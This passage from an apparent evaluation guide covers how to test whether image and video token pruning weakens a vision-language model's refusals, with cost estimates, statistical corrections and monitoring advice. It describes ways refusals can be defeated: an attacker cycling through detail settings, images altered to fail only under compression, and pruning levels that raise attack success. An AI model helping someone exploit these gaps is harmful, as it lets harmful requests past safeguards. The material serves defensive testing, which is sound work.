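Repeating the full-token run flips about a third as many answers, so not all 35 changes should be attributed to pruning. The 3-point fall in the refusal rate is harder to attribute to ordinary variation, which produced equal losses and gains. Random pruning lowered the rate much less, which suggests that the choice of tokens caused the fall. To confirm this, the operator should make a new paired table comparing deployed and random pruning, since a significant result for only one method doesn't prove that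 the two differ. If the difference held up and downsampling gave equally good answers to ordinary questions, downsampling would be the better choice here.

The judge can also make mistakes. People can check all 35 flipped pairs in an hour or two, without knowing which answer came from the pruned model. This would reveal cases where the pruned model still refused, but without the stock phrases. It would miss errors that the judge made in both runs, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of the other pairs.

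### The cost of covering every setting

Image and video settings can mostly be tested separately, because image budgets don't affect a test that contains only video, and video settings don't affect still images. Suppose an operator offers five image budgets, three video pruning rates and two frame rates. Testing every combination would take 30 configurations, but testing images and video separately takes five for images and six for video, or 11 in total. Only conversations that mix images and video would need further combinations.

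Running the model on still images is cheap. At Anthropic's prices, the image tokens for a thousand 1,000 × 1,000 pictures cost about $5.18 on Claude Opus 5.5. Testing 2,000 pictures at five settings would cost around $50, plus the text, the answers and the judge. Human review costs more. If 7% of answers flip, reviewers have 140 pairs of answers to read for each setting, which takes nearly five hours at two minutes a pair. Tests with agents and attacks built for a particular setting cost far more again, so expense is a serious objection to them.

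Testing more settings also produces more false alarms. With 11 settings and a 5% threshold, an operator would get at least one false alarm about half the time, even if compression had no effect. One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.45%. The result in the worked example would not be significant at that threshold. An operator who saw that result at one of 11 settings should repeat the test at that setting with new prompts before drawing a conclusion.

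Testing only the full token set and the lowest token budget could miss the worst setting if it lies between them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, attack success rose with moderate pruning and fell only at extreme pruning ratios. A better minimum is to test the full token set, the lowest budget, the setting that most users get and at least one in the middle. If results differ much between neighbouring settings, the operator can test more points between them.

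If users can choose a setting, the amount of traffic it receives is a poor guide to its importance. Most people may never change the detail setting, but an attacker can try every value and keep the one that works. If five settings each lost a different 25 of the 255 refusals in the example, someone who tried all five could get past 125 of them. Real losses would probably overlap, so this is an upper limit, but an average across settings can still understate the risk from someone who tries them all.

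Offering fewer image-detail settings reduces both the testing and the risk. The saving from low detail may be too small to justify the extra work. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* compared low and automatic detail in five models on 1,730 visual reasoning questions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, concluded that image detail affects the bill much less than output length does, and that most users should leave it on auto. That test used only one benchmark, and a service that returns short labels for millions of video frames could more easily justify testing the setting it relies on.

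### Retesting and monitoring

Operators should repeat the test whenever the model, the token budget, the pruning method or the software that prepares images changes. Recording the model's name isn't enough because, as the GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 examples show, a default can change in a configuration file, and the same setting can mean something else after an upgrade. An automatic check can catch many of these changes by sending the same few images each time and comparing the token counts the service reports with earlier ones.

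For small updates, a subset of the full test may be enough. It should include prompts that flipped before and a fresh random sample, which avoids two problems with using only the flipped prompts. Sun and colleagues found that different methods mostly caused failures on different questions, so a set built from one method's failures could miss those of the next. Prompts picked because they flipped once will also tend to look better in the next run, since some of the original changes were due to chance.

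Once the service is running, each request's log should record the model version, the image size after processing, the number of visual tokens, the pruning rate and the frames used. An engineer investigating a harmful answer can then repeat the request with the same settings.

The operator can also rerun some live requests with full tokens in the background and compare the answers. This could reveal images that someone has altered to make the model fail only under compression. But a random sample would find few harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. So the operator should also rerun a larger share of the requests that a filter flags or that come from accounts with earlier violations. Rerunning requests means keeping or reprocessing users' pictures, so the operator first has to settle what its privacy terms allow.
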